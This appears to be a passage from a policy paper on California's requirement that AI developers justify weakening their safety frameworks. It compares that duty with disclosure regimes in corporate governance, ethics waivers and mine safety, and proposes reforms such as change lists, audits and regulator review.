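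Morrison was not the only case. *Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) looked at companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, that departed from the code year after year. It found signs that investors tolerated this more readily when the share price was doing well. A share price is easier to check than whether an unusual board structure makes sense. If investors in AI developers behave the same way, they will ask about a weakened framework only after something has gone wrong.

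Later codes didn't solve the problem. In 2014, 94% of companies complied with every provision or all but one or two, according to a speech by the chairman of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the code, reported in Hinks's *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’* (2015). That figure may overstate compliance. When the FRC reviewed a random sample of 100 companies in 2020, an unexpectedly high number claimed full compliance but couldn't demonstrate it in their reports, according to HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021). The FRC complained in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) that too many companies strove to declare strict compliance, which led to boilerplate. Shrives and Brennan had already warned in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (2015) that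 companies were under pressure to comply when they should have been giving better explanations.

The FRC has also found it hard to define a good explanation. In 2012 it introduced a call for explanations to be "convincing". An article in Board Agenda argues that this turned explanations into rhetorical devices, because a company can convince readers through skilful writing. In March 2026, 34 years after the first British code, the FRC was still advising companies on how to write clear and meaningful explanations. *Thirty Years and Done* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2022) argues for abolishing the whole approach.

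Developers covered by California's law face weaker demands than these British companies in two ways. The British code is a shared standard that the companies don't control, so a reader can see at once that a company has fallen short of it, whereas an AI developer is measured only against its own earlier text. British companies also have to explain a departure in each annual report for as long as it continues. A developer explains a weakening only once, and is then fully compliant again because the weaker text has become its framework.

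### Exceptions to corporate ethics codes

Before Enron collapsed, its board let senior executives, including the finance chief, Andy Fastow, take lucrative stakes in entities that Enron used to move assets and debts off its books. Congress responded with Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required companies to disclose whether they had a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, and to promptly disclose any change to the code or any waiver (permission to depart from it). The section didn't ban such conflicts of interest, and each company decided how strict its code would be, as with safety frameworks.

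Rodrigues and Stegemoller, in *Placebo Ethics*, picked 200 public companies at random and found that together they had disclosed one waiver of their ethics codes in five years. To check whether waivers were really that rare, they used another rule, which requires companies to report dealings with their own executives at the end of the year. If a company reported a deal that its code forbids, it must have waived the code and should have disclosed the waiver.

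This check turned up 33 instances in which a company seemed to have broken the disclosure rule. In another 70, the company had no waiver to disclose because its code was too weak to forbid the deal. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found only 36 waivers across all American public companies in six years. Share prices generally didn't react to them, and the researchers suspect that companies disclosed only the harmless ones.

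The 70 weak codes matter most for AI because they suggest that a company can avoid disclosing broken promises by promising less. But the study doesn't show that Section 406 caused the weakness. *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers under SOX* (2010), a post on the legal blog Truth on the Market, welcomes the findings but concedes that the codes might have been just as weak before the law. Its author had predicted that companies would rewrite their codes to avoid disclosing waivers, so he was conceding a point against his own prediction. Companies' disclosures of changes to their codes might help to settle whether the law weakened them. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, examined the filings on changes and waivers from 2004 to 2020, but filings about changes can't identify a code that was weak from the start.

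In *Placebo Statutes?*, Langevoort (2010) doubts that all 70 codes were improper. He thinks a sound code needs to forbid only conflicts of interest that are undisclosed or unfair to the company, and that independent directors can approve the rest. But he agrees that Section 406 produced little of value, and describes how lawyers and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, made it meaningless.

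The SEC defined a waiver as the approval of a "material departure" from the code, but didn't say whether this included a deal that the directors had approved under a procedure in the code. An American Bar Association committee told the SEC that such an approval was not a waiver and asked it to say so in the rule. The SEC adopted the rule without addressing the point. Langevoort suspects that lawyers then passed the narrow reading on to one another, and he knew of no prominent case in which the SEC challenged it. At least one company wrote into its code that an approval isn't a waiver.

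The same could happen to California's term "material modification." If the Attorney General doesn't define it, developers' lawyers will settle its meaning among themselves, and they have good reason to choose a narrow one. A developer could also argue that it isn't modifying its framework when it takes a step the framework already allows, such as relaxing its safeguards under a competitor clause.

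Langevoort doesn't think the lawyers behaved badly. He writes that most of them feel no moral obligation to fill gaps that Congress or an agency has left in a rule, especially when the agency shows little interest in doing so. He also argues that disclosure duties have a benefit that a count of filings would miss. Executives will conceal the worst deals whatever the law requires, he says, but a duty to disclose makes the concealment itself unlawful, which gives investors a remedy when the truth comes out. He thought Section 406 added little even in this respect, because other laws already provided that remedy. California's duty could help the Attorney General in a similar way if a developer hid that it had weakened a commitment and an accident followed, although the maximum fine is small.

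Ethics codes may do some good even if companies rarely disclose exceptions to them. *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* (Venzuela, 2016) reports research which found that companies corrected their published earnings less often when their senior financial officers had adopted a code. Such corrections are often associated with mismanagement. But well-run companies may be more likely both to adopt a code and to get their accounts right the first time. The finding is also about having a code, so it is weak evidence about the effect of having to report departures from one.

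### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A few months later, Congress responded with a provision in a financial reform law. It required companies that owned American mines and filed reports with the SEC to list serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. A company that received an imminent danger order, which is more serious than an ordinary citation, had to file a separate report within four business days.

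All of this information was already public. The federal mine-safety agency had run an online database since 2000 and usually posted inspection results within a day. The law only repeated the information where investors would see it. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore test whether wider circulation changes conduct even when it reveals nothing new.

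The researchers compared mines whose owners filed with the SEC with mines whose owners didn't, using data from 2002 to 2013. Their analysis of citations included 2,726 mines covered by the new rule and 23,533 that weren't. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the other mines from the change at the covered mines. If citations had fallen by 15% at covered mines and by 4% elsewhere, the researchers would attribute the 4% to things that affected all mines, such as better equipment, and roughly the remaining 11 percentage points to the rule.

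Citations per hour of inspection fell by an estimated 11%, and injuries fell by 13%. But workers at covered coal mines also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Christensen and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that the disaster itself frightened the owners of covered mines more than other owners. The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade beforehand. They also responded alike when fatal accidents led to a tougher safety law for all mines in 2006, so owners that file with the SEC don't seem to react more strongly to disasters in general.

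Inspectors might also have gone easier on covered mines, knowing that a serious citation would now reach investors. Christensen and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's finding that restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles became more likely to award hygiene scores just above a grade boundary once they knew that customers would see the grade. But if inspectors had been downgrading serious citations at the mines, minor ones should have increased, and they didn't. Leniency also can't explain why fewer miners got hurt.

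Investors probably contributed to the improvement. After a company reported an imminent danger order, its shares fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, and funds with a stated preference for socially responsible investments reduced them most. The reaction was stronger than when a citation appeared only on the agency's website. On the volatility assumed earlier, the study of 88 missed climate targets could not have detected a fall as small as 0.41%, so the lack of a visible reaction to those missed targets is weak evidence that investors didn't care.

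Managers may have responded for other reasons too. Senior managers have to certify a company's financial reports, so the rule brought the safety record to their attention every quarter, and some may have felt ashamed of it.

Publicity may not have made the mines safer by itself, because a regulator was also enforcing safety rules. Inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The agency imposed more than $152 million in fines in 2011 and could close a mine. The mines in the comparison group faced the same inspections and fines, so the study measures what publicity adds to safety rules that a regulator already enforces. It doesn't show what publicity would achieve without such rules.

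### Why the mine owners responded

The table compares the four cases with California's duty.

| | Who decides that there is something to disclose | Can readers compare companies? | Where the disclosure appears | What stands behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate targets | The company | Partly | Company reports and a survey | Very little | Nearly a third of companies let a target vanish |
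| British governance code | The company, measured against a shared code | Yes on compliance, hardly on reasons | Annual report | Shareholders | Compliance rose, but most reasons were poor |
| Waivers of ethics codes | The company | No | Filing with the SEC or website | A regulator that showed little interest | Almost no waivers disclosed |
| Mine safety | Government inspectors | Yes | Financial reports | Inspections, fines and closures | Fewer citations and injuries |
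| California's justification duty | The developer | No | The developer's website | Fines for a missing or false reason | Too early to tell |

A mine owner has to report every serious citation an inspector issues, even if no investor would care, because the law has no materiality threshold. AI developers decide for themselves whether a change is material, as companies did with waivers.

Published justifications also lack numbers that would let anyone rank developers, whereas investors can rank mine owners by citations or injuries. Zhu's counts of weakened commitments come closest to such numbers, but they give large and small changes equal weight. Developers could make comparison easier by setting numerical limits, as xAI did for dishonesty until June 2026.

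The effect of a disclosure may depend on where it appears. The mine-safety agency's website ranked about 54,500th among American websites by traffic in 2015, and putting the same facts in financial reports was enough to reduce injuries. Rodrigues and Stegemoller concluded that disclosure on a website is inadequate for regulating securities. California requires developers to publish their justifications on their own websites, which is a particular weakness for documents that few people read, such as Anthropic's compliance framework.

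Readers also have to be willing to act on what they read. People who invest in mines lose money when accidents lead to fines and closures, and some of them also object to unsafe mines on principle. Investors in AI developers may object to unsafe practices on principle too, but they often stand to gain financially when a developer weakens its safety commitments.

California's Attorney General can enforce the duty to publish a justification, but only when the reason is missing or false. The mine inspectors enforced safety standards for the mines, and investors could learn from the disclosures how well each company had met them. Readers of a justification learn only that a developer has changed its own standard and what reason it gives.

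The mines had all of these advantages, so we can't tell from them which ones a disclosure law needs. The study isolates only the effect of putting the facts where investors would see them. Compliance with the British code rose even though shareholders largely ignored companies' explanations, which suggests that a regulator doesn't always have to judge those explanations. But those companies had a common standard to move towards, which California doesn't give developers.

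The EU's code of practice comes closer to the conditions at the mines because it covers every update and holds frameworks to an outside standard. But investors and customers may never see the changelog, the part of the disclosure that would be most useful to them.

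## Changes to the duty that could make weakening harder

The easiest way to strengthen California's duty would be to make developers publish an account of what changed, which the EU's AI Office already receives. More ambitious proposals would delay a change, submit it to an auditor or a regulator, or forbid it. But a stronger rule also gives developers more reason to promise little in the first place.

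### A list of every change

Zhu proposes that a developer list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. At present a developer can give one honest reason for a whole revision and leave readers to find the changes themselves.

When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, only the redline marked all five material changes. Four weakened a commitment and one added a new commitment. Zhu counted 15 marked passages in the redline, six of them minor edits such as a new date. People who read only the changelog and version history would have learned that the company had changed how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, but not in which direction. They would not have learned that it had also changed the comparison that determines whether a Risk Report has to cover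 an internal model.

A good rule would require both a redline and a list of changes that labels each as weakening or strengthening the commitments. A redline doesn't include those labels, and one for version 3.0, with its 86 material changes, would have been hard to follow. Software can produce the redline in minutes. The list might take staff a few days after a major rewrite, which is little compared with the effort Anthropic put into explaining version 3.0.

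The entries below show what a list could look like. Zhu found that the developers' own accounts didn't identify any of these changes.

| Revision | Old text | New text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Pause scaling or delay deployment whenever safeguards fall behind | "Act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the safeguards are in place | Weaker |
| OpenAI 2 | No such exemption | Models adapted from one below the "high" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures | Weaker |
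| Anthropic 3.0 | Plans for security audits, including tests by renowned outside experts | A general statement about testing and review in the compliance framework | Moved |

The first entry in such a list would have mattered most. It would have shown in October 2024 that Anthropic had already loosened its best-known commitment, though a narrower promise to pause training remained in place until 2026.

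A developer could still comply in form only. Zhu warns of redlines that mark every edit without flagging the material ones. A company could also describe a weakening as a clarification, much as Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" a definition that became vaguer. Requiring developers to label each change as stronger, weaker, both, removed, moved or new would make this harder. A developer that labeled a weakened commitment "stronger" would break the ban on false statements, whereas "updated" is true of any change. The law should also make developers keep old versions online so that readers can check the labels.

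### A definition of material modification

Developers will leave changes off the list if they can call them immaterial. A legislature could adopt Zhu's test of whether a change alters a commitment in any of six respects. Zhu rejected two simpler tests because counting every edit would bury the important ones, and looking only at words like "will" and "may" would miss most of the material changes.

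Lawyers would word commitments to get around any definition. For example, Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the commitment, but a list that begins with "such as" only as examples. If the law did the same, developers would have a reason to write "such as" everywhere, so they could later delete items without explanation.

Two further rules would close larger gaps. The law could define a material change by comparison with the framework in force a year earlier, so that a series of small edits would count together. It could also count the use of an exception as a modification. A company would then have to publish a justification when it invoked a competitor clause or exempted a type of model, as xAI did with its coding model. These rules would create more paperwork, including for some changes that few people care about.

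California would probably need a new statute to change the duty. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make rules about some of its definitions, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes for the legislature to make, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this is tolerable in a state that passes hundreds of bills a year. But a federal law can take years to amend, so the group wants an agency to be able to update a federal standard.

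### Publication before the change takes effect

An advance-notice rule would require a developer to publish its new text, list and reason perhaps 30 days before the change took effect, and the old text would bind it until then. The company in the March 2027 example could not have released its model until 31 March, and critics could have objected while the old promise was still in force.

The cost of waiting grows with a company's revenue, while the fine does not. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $183 million a day, a 30-day delay to a model that would have added 5% to sales would cost about $275 million. But a company that plans ahead can give notice a month before release and lose almost nothing. The rule would therefore mostly deter last-minute weakenings, such as those made just after a model fails a test, and these are probably the ones most worth deterring.

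A company could avoid the delay by announcing several relaxations before it needs them. The law could limit this by having a notice expire if the company didn't make the change within, say, 60 days. Advance notice also wouldn't ensure that anyone thinks harder about the decision. Experiments by Tetlock and colleagues suggest that, for that to happen, the board would have to see the draft reason before it voted.

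### A reason that addresses the risk

The law could also require the developer's justification to address the risk that the old commitment guarded against. American courts already expect something similar of federal agencies, because judges can set aside arbitrary decisions.

In 1981 the federal car-safety agency scrapped a rule that would have made carmakers install airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers had planned to rely mainly on automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be confident that the rule would do much good. The Supreme Court rejected this explanation in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983) because, even if the agency was right about the belts, it hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags instead. A majority of the justices also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, since a belt that fastens itself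 stays fastened until somebody detaches it.

*FCC v. Fox* (2009) was about the broadcasting regulator's decision to stop tolerating isolated swear words on television. The Court upheld the regulator's explanation by five votes to four. It held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain more fully if it now contradicts the facts on which it based the old policy, or if people have relied heavily on that policy.

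A developer could answer similar questions:

- Which commitment are you weakening, and what risk did it address?
- What now protects people against that risk, or why do you accept more of it?
- If you have changed your mind about the facts, what is the evidence?
- What milder change did you consider, and why did you reject it?
- Who relied on the old commitment?

Anthropic's one-sentence reason for revising the risk tiers in its compliance framework would fail at the first question. Its defence of version 3.0 would do much better, but it explained only why the strictest safeguards were out of reach, not why Anthropic also dropped the promise to pause until attainable ones were in place. The agency in *State Farm* left a similar gap when it explained the problem with detachable belts but not why it gave up on airbags. Under *Fox*, Anthropic would also have had to discuss the employees who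 joined partly because of the promise.

Other parts of these cases don't carry over to a private company. An agency pursues aims that Congress set, so a court can reject reasons unrelated to them. A company may lawfully want to keep up with its competitors, so California would have to specify that this isn't a sufficient reason for accepting a catastrophic risk. An agency also has to support its decision with a record that a court can examine, while a developer's test results stay in its own files. And when a court sets aside the repeal of a rule, the agency has to reconsider, but nobody currently has the power to make a developer reconsider a weakened promise.

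Companies also have free-speech rights. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer might bring a similar challenge against a duty to discuss disputed risks. A duty to list edits to the developer's safety commitments should be easier to defend, because the list is factual.

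Companies could meet this requirement with boilerplate, as many British companies did under the governance code, so someone would have to assess their answers. For example, a company could answer the fourth question with "We considered alternatives and judged them less suitable," and readers would learn nothing from it.

### An outside auditor's opinion

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer has to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments, so the final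 law should match the engrossed bill.

The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the section that contains the justification duty. If the developer changed its framework without giving a reason, the auditor would have to decide whether the change was material, so auditors may end up defining "material" because the legislature didn't. But they don't have to say whether a change was sound, and an annual audit could come many months after a weakening.

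California's 2026 laws are mainly about who may audit. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations that must meet requirements for expertise, methods and independence. The same day, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. These laws could increase the supply of credible auditors, but neither obliges a developer to hire one when it weakens its framework.

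An auditor's opinion on the change itself could cover whether the developer's list of changes is complete, whether the evidence the developer cites exists and supports its reason, and whether the change increases the risk. An auditor who has both texts can settle the first question fairly easily. The second requires access to internal tests. The third would be the most useful to readers, but auditors have few agreed standards for answering it. The auditor must also start from the old framework because, as Zhu points out, someone who works only from the current text will accept every silent change as the new baseline.

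A developer could satisfy such a rule by asking the auditor a narrow question, or by replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. Illinois's ban on contingent payments doesn't prevent that, because the developer still chooses the auditor. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the developer.

### A regulator able to reject the reason

A regulator could have 30 days to reject the notice, and if it did, the old commitment would stay in force. It could apply a test like the one in *Fox*, accepting the notice if the developer admitted the change, dealt with the risk and had evidence for its claims, even if the regulator would have decided differently. This would fix the most basic weakness of California's duty, which a developer can satisfy with a bad reason as long as it is true.

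The regulator would need staff who can follow the technical arguments, and developers could hire the same people for far more money. Politicians could also put pressure on the regulator. The Pentagon dispute showed that part of a government may want fewer restrictions, and a regulator under that pressure might approve everything. After an accident, a developer could then tell a court that the state had accepted its reason for weakening the commitment. A developer could also propose a larger weakening than it wanted, then settle for less and present the difference as a concession.

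A power to reject changes would also be unfair on its own. A company that had promised outside testing would need permission to stop it, while a rival that had never promised any could skip it without permission. The power is therefore a poor choice unless every developer has to meet some minimum standard.

### A substantive floor

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk, even if the developer finds one in a model already on the market. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set minimum safety measures, based on best practices that companies have already adopted. It also praised the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York later amended the Act to follow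 California's template.

If the law set a minimum level for safety commitments, weakening them below that level would be unlawful whatever reason a company gave, so the duty to justify would no longer apply. The minimum would also stop companies from going below it because their competitors had.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues repeat the objection that early rules may entrench ineffective policies. This objection is more convincing for risk analysis than for governance. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between common and leading practice in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that copied the best of its peers would score 75%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the median was 17% and such a company would score 39%. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while the methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.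 So a legislature could begin by requiring a senior risk officer and an internal audit, and leave capability thresholds until later. Only Anthropic described such an officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

Even these requirements would be easy to meet on paper, since a company can appoint a risk officer and then ignore the officer. If regulators make the leading companies' practices mandatory, companies also have less reason to adopt better practices before others do. And a minimum standard that is too low might encourage stricter developers to weaken their commitments to match it, so they would still need to explain any weakening, even if they stayed above the minimum.

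A floor is politically the hardest of these changes to achieve. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, state bills that closely match existing industry practice have become law, while the most demanding ones have failed. After fierce opposition, New York, like California, removed an audit duty before its law was final. But the unanimous vote in the Illinois House suggests that more demanding bills may now have a better chance of passing.

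### Whether developers would promise less

The main objection to these changes is that developers need to be able to revise their frameworks easily. If revision is difficult, they may keep outdated commitments or, as Karnofsky's comments about Anthropic's policy suggest, avoid making strong ones. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that discretionary wording may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain.

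The objection holds when a developer's expected loss from weakening a promise exceeds the promise's value. Suppose a promise is worth 10 to a developer in trust and recruitment, and there is a 30% chance that the developer will later want to weaken it. If the developer would lose 25.7 by weakening it, the earlier model's figure for an obscure change with a weak reason, the expected loss is 7.7 and the developer makes the promise. If a stricter duty raises the loss to 40, the expected loss is 12 and the developer doesn't make the promise. These values are invented, but at some point a stricter duty must start to reduce the number of promises.

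The proposals differ in how much they burden a developer with a good reason to weaken a commitment. A list and a definition mainly make changes harder to hide, so they add little burden. A regulator's veto makes every weakening slower and less certain, including the sensible ones. American agencies may have had a similar problem. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that demanding court review pushed the car-safety agency away from writing rules and towards ordering recalls.

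Losing some promises may be acceptable, though. A promise that a company can drop whenever it becomes inconvenient gives little protection, and it can do harm if employees and critics rely on it. Fewer, more reliable commitments could be worth more. Developers could also attach expiry dates. "We will use an outside laboratory until the end of 2028" is a firm promise that doesn't bind the company to an outdated test forever. The developer should still have to list the expiry, or companies could let their commitments run out unnoticed.

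### Strengthenings and urgent changes

A lighter procedure for strengthenings would answer part of the objection. A developer that adds a test or lowers a threshold could make the change at once and publish a list of changes with a short reason afterwards. It is harder to decide how to treat mixed changes, which strengthen a commitment in one way and weaken it in another. If Meta's looser rule for high-risk models counted as a strengthening because it also required better evidence, companies could avoid the full procedure by attaching a small improvement to each weakening. The safer rule is to treat a mixed change as a weakening unless the developer can separate the two parts, in which case the strengthening could take effect immediately.

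Some weakenings are urgent. A developer might discover that a required test exposes dangerous information, or that a monitoring system has a security hole and must be switched off. The duty could let it act immediately if it told the regulator the same day and published its reason within a week, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The change would expire after 60 days unless the developer had completed the ordinary procedure. Federal agencies can similarly skip public comment when they have good cause. A rival's new model shouldn't count as an emergency, because competitors release models so often that developers would soon be using the exception routinely.
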